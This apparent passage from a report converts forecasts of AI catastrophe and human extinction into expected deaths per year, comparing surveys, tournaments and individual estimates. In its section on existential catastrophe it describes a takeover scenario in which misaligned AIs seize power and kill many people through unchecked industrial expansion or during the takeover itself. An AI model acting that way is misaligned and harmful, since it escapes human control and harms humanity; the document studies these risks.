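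The UN's projection may be too high. The UN lowered it in both 2022 and 2024, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The 2019 edition had the population still growing in 2100, at 10.9 billion. The 2022 edition had it peaking at 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition had a lower peak two years earlier. The economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author now project a peak of 9.0 billion in 2056, according to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report.

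Ageing wouldn't offset this kind of error, because the people missing due to lower birth rates are all young. If the gap of about 0.9 billion in 2056 consists entirely of people under 30, an extinction that year would cause 9% fewer deaths and about 13% fewer lost years of life than the UN's projection implies. The UN's 95% interval for 2100 is 9.05 to 11.44 billion, only about 12% either side of its central figure.

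### The reference case under each count

The next table shows recalculated figures for the reference case, a 10% risk spread evenly over the 100 years from 2026. All figures are averages over the century.

| People counted | Average number alive | Expected deaths per year | Years lost per death | Expected DALYs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's population, with no change in size or ages | 8.3 billion | 8.3 million | 55.3 | 459 million |
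| Only people alive today | 4.0 billion | 4.0 million | 35.5 | 143 million |
| Everyone alive at the time | 9.9 billion | 9.9 million | 48.6 | 481 million |

Counting everyone alive at the time matches the GBD, which counts each year's deaths in that year's population, regardless of when people were born. According to the United Nations, just under 5 million children died before the age of 5 in 2023. If the GBD counted only people who were alive in 1990, when its estimates begin, it would leave out all of these deaths, and the burden of childhood diseases would seem to have disappeared.

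A comparison with the GBD should therefore use 481 million DALYs for an average year of the century, and 459 million for 2026 alone, because growth and ageing have not yet had an effect. Simply multiplying by today's population underestimates the century's average DALYs by only 5%, but expected deaths by 16%. The figure of 143 million covers only what people alive today stand to lose. Comparing it with the GBD's figures would make extinction look less important than it is, unless the disease figures were also limited to people alive today.

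Neither count includes people who are never born, because someone who never existed can't fall ill or die. The GBD treats ordinary deaths the same way. When a woman dies in childbirth at 25, it counts the roughly 64 years she loses under its reference table, but nothing for the children she might have had later. An extinction in 2051 would prevent more than 100 million births in the following year alone, but these would add nothing to the extinction's DALYs, so people who value those lives need a different measure.

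### A simulation over 1.6 million years

*Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025), by three economists at National Chung-Hsing University in Taiwan, uses such a measure. It estimates the benefit of halving all non-natural catastrophic risk from 2026 to 2125. Non-natural risks are those that humans at least partly cause, such as nuclear war, engineered viruses and AI. The model treats each catastrophe as an extinction.

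The model starts with a constant annual probability of extinction, R. For each possible final year, it multiplies the years humanity would have lasted by the chance of extinction in that year, then adds up the results to get humanity's expected survival time. The economists then repeated the calculation with R halved for the first 100 years. They multiplied the extra survival time by a fixed population of about 8.4 billion to get years of life saved. The model stops after 1.6 million years because *Homo erectus* lasted about 1.8 million years and our species has already existed for 0.2 million.

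Published forecasts suggest a plausible range for R of 0.073% to 1.5% a year, or about 7% to 77% over a century. Within this range, halving the risk adds 35 to 49 years to humanity's expected survival, which amounts to 296 to 412 billion years of life.

The benefit changes surprisingly little when the risk varies by a factor of 20. The reason is that with a constant risk, humanity can expect to survive for about 1/R years. If R is small, halving it for a century lowers the chance of extinction in that century by about 50R. The expected gain is one multiplied by the other:

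50R × 1/R = 50 years

Doubling the risk doubles the chance that the effort prevents an extinction but halves how long humanity can expect to survive afterwards. At the highest risks, the gain falls below 50 years because humanity is quite likely to die out during the century even with the risk halved.

This also explains why shortening the horizon from 1.6 million years to 10,000 barely changed the extra survival time, which surprised the economists. Even at the low end of their range, humanity's expected survival is only about 1,400 years, so humanity would almost certainly be extinct long before year 10,000.

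The model handles discounting badly. Discount rates above 0.0001% a year produced negative benefits at some levels of risk, which makes no sense for a measure that only makes extinction less likely. The economists attribute this partly to the model's assumption that humanity will certainly go extinct within the 1.6 million years.

Population growth matters far more over this horizon than over a century. The economists found that faster growth increased the years of life saved, and that any rate above 0.1% a year sent the total towards infinity, so they had to test much lower rates. Growth of just 1 in 100,000 a year, if it continued for 1.6 million years, would multiply the population by about 9 million. The UN instead projects that the population will be shrinking before the end of this century.

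In the reference case, halving a 10% risk would prevent about 5% of an average loss of 481 billion years, or 24 billion DALYs over the century. The economists' method gives about 409 billion years of life, 17 times as many, mainly because it also counts the lives of everyone who would be born after the extinction was avoided. Dividing that by 100 gives 4.1 billion a year, which can't be compared with the GBD's total of 2.80 billion DALYs for all diseases and injuries worldwide, because the GBD doesn't count the future descendants of the people whose deaths it records.

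## Forecasts of AI catastrophe converted into deaths per year

People who work on AI often summarise its danger as p(doom), their best guess at the probability that AI causes a doomsday-scale disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some of them mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation. Many also don't specify the period their estimate covers. A p(doom) of 10% could therefore mean about 4 million expected deaths a year or 83 million, depending on which outcome and period the forecaster meant.

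Each figure below is expected deaths per year, averaged over the period the forecast covers and based on today's population of 8.3 billion. The long-range figures would be somewhat higher if they counted everyone alive at the time.

### Existential catastrophe and the share of people killed

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a chance of about 10% that "unaligned AI", meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, would cause an existential catastrophe by 2120. He warned, in a passage quoted in Aird's database, that such numbers are only meant to show the right order of magnitude. The reference case, which gives 8.3 million expected deaths a year, has the same probability and period but covers only extinction. Ord's estimate also includes catastrophes in which the death toll might be small, such as AI systems taking permanent control of the world but leaving most people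 alive.

The conversion therefore also needs the share of people who would die if the catastrophe happened. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seized effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die on average, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%.

Most of the deaths in his estimate come from industrial expansion. AIs that built factories and power plants without limit could make the Earth uninhabitable, for example by boiling the oceans, even if they had no wish to harm anyone. Greenblatt thinks they might well avoid this, because keeping people alive would probably cost them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people only slightly might be willing to pay that. He puts the chance of extinction through industrial expansion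 at 15%. The takeover itself could also kill many people, since AIs might find it easier to seize or keep power that way, and he allows a small chance that AIs would actively want people dead. Combining these routes gives a 25% chance that everyone dies and a 75% chance that some survive, in which case about 35% of people die on average:

25% × 100% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%

With Greenblatt's rounded figure of 50%, Ord's forecast converts to 4.15 million expected deaths a year, half from extinction and half from takeovers that leave survivors.

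Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative. One reader of the post put the chance that the AIs would care about people even a little at no more than 10–15%. If nobody died in those cases and everyone died in the rest, the share killed would be 85–90%, and Ord's forecast would convert to between 7.1 and 7.5 million deaths a year. Greenblatt's definition of death also includes changing people's minds without their consent so drastically that they become very different people, which no mortality statistics would record.

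This disagreement changes the answer by less than a factor of two, far less than disagreement about the probability does. In a reply to Ord, James Fodor put the existential risk from unaligned AI over the next 100 years at 0.05%, a two-hundredth of Ord's figure. With the same 50% share killed, that comes to about 21,000 expected deaths a year. Fodor considered only one way that AI could cause a catastrophe and left out others, such as deliberate misuse. He too asked readers not to take his number very seriously.

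Some writers treat Ord's figures as forecasts of extinction. The Giblin Lecture published by the Australian Treasury defines extinction as the complete loss of our species and then gives Ord's 1 in 6 as the odds of it, but that is his figure for existential catastrophe from all causes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) does the same and also moves the end of the period from 2120 to 2100. Spreading the AI part of that restated forecast, 10 percentage points, over the 74 years left in the century would give 11.2 million deaths a year, 2.7 times the corrected figure.

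The share killed also depends on how a study defines existential catastrophe. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The study used a much narrower definition than Ord's. Apart from extinction, it counted only catastrophes that kept the world's population below 1 million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years, so a takeover that left billions of people alive in a growing economy would not qualify.

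Nearly everyone dies in most of the qualifying outcomes, so the share killed is close to 100%. Averaged over the 78 years to the end of 2100, the concerned group's forecast converts to about 21 million deaths a year and the sceptics' to about 128,000. Applying Greenblatt's 50% would wrongly halve both figures.

### Forecasts that end in 2100

Converting a forecast of extinction into deaths doesn't require an estimate of the share of people killed. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the forecasts for engineered pathogens, also covered AI. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and had experts and superforecasters debate their predictions. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. The tournament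 counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction, but a few thousand survivors would barely change the number of deaths.

From 2022 to the end of 2100 is 78 years. For the AI experts:

3% × 8.3 billion ÷ 78 ≈ 3.2 million expected deaths a year

Dividing by 100 instead would give 2.5 million, which is 22% too low. The superforecasters' 0.38% converts to about 404,000 a year.

Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The superforecasters' good record covers only short periods, and nobody has a record of forecasting 78 years ahead. The AI experts knew more about the technology, but people who believe that AI is dangerous may be more likely to become experts on its risks.

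These forecasts are now four years old. A more recent one comes from Metaculus, an online platform that combines its users' predictions. As of March 2026, its users gave a mean probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and *The Economics of p(doom)* attributes about 3 percentage points of that to AI. Spread over the remaining 75 years, the AI share comes to about 3.3 million expected deaths a year, close to the figure for the tournament's AI experts.

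### Catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity or more

The tournament also asked about catastrophes in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of one by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. Both figures include extinction. Subtracting the extinction forecasts leaves a chance of about 1.75% for superforecasters and 9% for AI experts that a catastrophe kills more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone. The subtraction is approximate, because the median forecaster on one question may not be the median forecaster on the other.

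A partial catastrophe needs its own term in the sum. At the minimum death toll of 10%, the AI experts' forecast gives:

9% × 10% × 8.3 billion ÷ 78 ≈ 960,000 expected deaths a year

Adding the 3.2 million from extinction makes 4.15 million. The superforecasters' total rises from 404,000 to about 590,000.

These totals are minimums because they assume that partial catastrophes kill exactly a tenth of humanity, and most would kill more. In the AI experts' forecast, partial catastrophes would add as many expected deaths as extinction if they killed a third of humanity on average. In the superforecasters' forecast, the same would be true at an average of 22%. Extinction could easily account for half or more of the expected deaths in these AI forecasts, compared with only a small part of those from asteroids.

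The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of AI experts and superforecasters, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey from 19 May to 10 June 2026, which again asked about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10% of people within five years. This time the forecasts were conditional on how fast AI improves. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

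The panel's report gives no separate forecast for extinction, so the average share killed has to come from elsewhere. In the 2022 tournament, extinction made up a quarter of the AI experts' probability of catastrophe (3% out of 12%). If the same ratio holds and the other three quarters of catastrophes kill only the minimum, the average share killed is:

25% × 100% + 75% × 10% = 32.5%

Averaged over the 74.5 years from mid-2026 to the end of 2100, the slow scenario gives about 720,000 expected deaths a year and the rapid one about 3.6 million. If every catastrophe killed only 10% of people, the figures would be about 220,000 and 1.1 million.

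Each figure applies only if its scenario comes true, so neither is an overall forecast. Someone who thought the two scenarios equally likely, and nothing in between possible, would take the average of about 2.2 million. The panel's written comments explain part of the gap. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

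The panel's definition requires more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period to die by the end of it. Between 3% and 4% of people die in any five years anyway, so an AI disaster that killed about 7% would meet the definition if it is taken literally.

Another problem is that deaths from a disaster with several causes could be counted twice. The same experts put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid, and the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk to AI. Some argued that AI is becoming involved in every path to catastrophe. If someone used AI to design a pathogen, its victims could count under both AI and pandemics. Madhav and colleagues' pandemic estimate excludes deliberate releases, so adding an AI entry to that figure would cause little double counting.

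Other surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a late-2025 study in which 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over several rounds. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome are more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and an event could cause such financial losses without killing anybody. The experts judged that, if the world carries on as usual, 18 of the 24 risks each have more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. Because of the lower threshold, this more alarming result can't be compared directly with the panel's forecasts.

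Misreading that 10% as a forecast of extinction within five years would give 166 million expected deaths a year for each risk. If every catastrophic outcome killed exactly 1 million people, the figure would be 20,000. Even that can't go in a table of deaths, because nobody knows how many of the outcomes would cause only financial losses. The 18 figures can't be added together either, because a single disaster could fall under several risks, such as cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities.

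The 2026 panel also forecast an even smaller event, one that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance of one by the end of 2050. If the event killed exactly 50 people, it would add only about one expected death a year. Events that kill between 50 people and hundreds of millions could add far more, but these forecasts don't include the probabilities of those death tolls.

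### Medians and means

The largest of these surveys is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues answered questions about the future of the technology. Each of them saw one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random:

| Event | Period | Number of answers | Median | Mean |
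|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | None given | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Only the last version can be converted into deaths per year, because the others set no time limit. The conversion also has to account for people who would survive. Disempowerment, in which humanity permanently loses control of its future, is close to what Greenblatt means by takeover, so his 50% is a reasonable estimate of the share of people who would die. With that share, the median of 5% gives 2.1 million expected deaths a year, and the mean of 14.4% gives 6.0 million.

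Using the survey's mean of 14.4% instead of its median of 5%, which shows what a typical researcher believes, almost triples the expected deaths per year. For example, five researchers who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 54% would have the same mean and median as the survey. Converting each answer separately gives between 415,000 and 22.4 million deaths a year, and the average of the five results is 6.0 million. This matches the result for the mean because expected deaths are proportional to probability. Anyone who gives each researcher's view equal weight should therefore use the mean.

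A few high answers can dominate the mean. In the example, the researcher who answered 54% supplies three quarters of the total. If that answer was careless, most of the 6.0 million is a mistake. Forecasters sometimes limit this effect by combining probabilities in other ways, such as converting each one to odds and taking the geometric mean. This gives 6.3% for these five answers, much closer to the median.

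The mean forecast can be more than three times the median. In July 2019, Metaculus users gave a median of 1% and a mean of 8% for the chance that no humans would be alive in 2100, according to Aird's database. In the 2022 tournament, leaving out a few people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of AI extinction from about 1 in a million to 37%. These convert to about 100 expected deaths a year at the low end and 39 million at the high end, a spread that the group's median doesn't show.

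The wording of the question also matters. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about AI causing either outcome in any way, though the narrower case can't be more likely than the broader one. Mentioning a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. The means differ less, at 19.4% for the narrower question and 16.2% for the broader one.

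Critics have asked whether worried researchers were more likely to take part, since only about 15% of those invited did. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, answers in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk and that about 95% of people who began the survey finished it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. This is good evidence that worried researchers didn't produce the result. It also means that many of the answers behind the 5% median came from people who had barely considered the question, which makes it weaker evidence about the risk itself.

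Another possibility, according to the FAQ, is that people who rarely use probabilities write 5% when they mean something tiny, such as 0.01%. If all respondents at the median had done so, the estimate would fall from 2.1 million deaths a year to about 4,000.

Equal weighting can't correct for an unusual group of respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an event at Harvard University where the audience answered a slightly altered version of the first question in the table. Before the event, their mean answer was 50.5%, three times that of the AI researchers, and their median was in the 40–60% range. They had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk from AI, so their average is weak evidence of what a wider group would think.

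### When the risk falls

A forecast for a whole century doesn't specify the risk in any particular year. If the reference case's 10% risk fell entirely within the next 20 years, at a constant annual probability of about 0.525%, expected deaths would be about 44 million in the first year and zero after the twentieth. The first-year figure is five times the 8.7 million expected if the same risk is spread over a century.

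If AI couldn't cause a catastrophe until it became much more capable, say in 2035, this year's expected deaths would be zero. Someone could therefore consistently believe that AI is extremely dangerous and that the expected deaths from it in 2027 are zero.

The 2026 panel gave forecasts for three dates, which show roughly how its experts spread the risk over time. In the slow scenario, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. In the next table, each date means the end of that year, and the share killed is 32.5%.

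| Period | Added probability, slow progress | Expected deaths per year | Added probability, rapid progress | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.08% | 480,000 | 1% | 6.0 million |
| 2031–2050 | 0.92% | 1.2 million | 4% | 5.4 million |
| 2051–2100 | 1% | 540,000 | 5% | 2.7 million |
| Whole period | 2% | 720,000 | 10% | 3.6 million |

If progress is rapid, the yearly risk is highest at the start, and averaging the risk through 2100 understates expected deaths in the next few years by about 40%. If progress is slow, the yearly risk peaks between 2031 and 2050. The risk of catastrophe by 2030 is more than 12 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one, and the risk by 2100 is five times as high.

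Some individual forecasts put the danger much closer. In September 2026, a colleague's resignation led Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, to say publicly that there was a more than 10% chance AI could kill all humans (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives the period as the next decade. A more than 10% chance of extinction within ten years means more than 83 million expected deaths a year. At the 2023 death rate, about 7% of the world's population would die of other causes in a decade, so his forecast implies that an average person is more likely to be killed by AI in the next ten years than to die of all other causes combined.

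The same paper cites two higher estimates that are harder to convert. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a period. That would be 41.5 million deaths a year if spread over a century, or 415 million a year if spread over a decade. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, which converts to 1.9 billion deaths a year under that condition. An unconditional figure would also require the probability of that condition and the risk if governments or companies did act.

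A related mistake is to compare expected deaths over the whole forecast period with deaths in a single year. With a population of 8 billion, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, which people sometimes compare with the roughly 60 million people who die each year. This makes AI seem almost three times as deadly as all other causes combined. Over a century, a 2% risk averages 1.6 million deaths a year, less than 3% of the number who die now.

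The total of 160 million expected deaths is the right figure for a single decision, because the deaths caused by delay are also counted as a total. Suppose a government could remove a 2% risk of extinction by delaying a technology that would prevent all 60 million ordinary deaths a year once it arrived. A two-year delay would lead to 120 million deaths that the technology would have prevented, fewer than the 160 million expected deaths the delay avoids. A three-year delay would lead to 180 million, more than it avoids.

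### The forecasts side by side

The table lists the forecasts from lowest to highest expected deaths per year. The oldest dates from 2020, and all the others except Fodor's reply to Ord come from the last four years. The two totals from the 2022 tournament are lower bounds because they count partial catastrophes at their minimum death toll of 10%. Each figure is an average over the stated period, and Hubinger's would apply for only ten years.

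| Forecaster and date | Event caused by AI | Years covered | Probability | Share killed | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| James Fodor, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 | 0.05% | 50% | 21,000 |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, narrowly defined | 78 | 0.12% | About 100% | 128,000 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 (medians) | Extinction | 78 | 0.38% | 100% | 404,000 |
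| | With partial catastrophes | 78 | Another 1.75% | At least 10% | At least 590,000 in total |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress (median) | More than 10% of people die | 74.5 | 2% | 32.5% | 720,000 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 | 5% | 50% | 2.1 million |
| Metaculus users, 2026 (mean) | Extinction or near-extinction | 75 | 3% | About 100% | 3.3 million |
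| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress (median) | More than 10% of people die | 74.5 | 10% | 32.5% | 3.6 million |
| AI experts, 2022 (medians) | Extinction | 78 | 3% | 100% | 3.2 million |
| | With partial catastrophes | 78 | Another 9% | At least 10% | At least 4.15 million in total |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 | 10% | 50% | 4.15 million |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction or disempowerment | 100 | 14.4% | 50% | 6.0 million |
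| Concerned group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe, narrowly defined | 78 | 20% | About 100% | 21 million |
| Evan Hubinger, 2026 | Extinction | 10 | More than 10% | 100% | More than 83 million |
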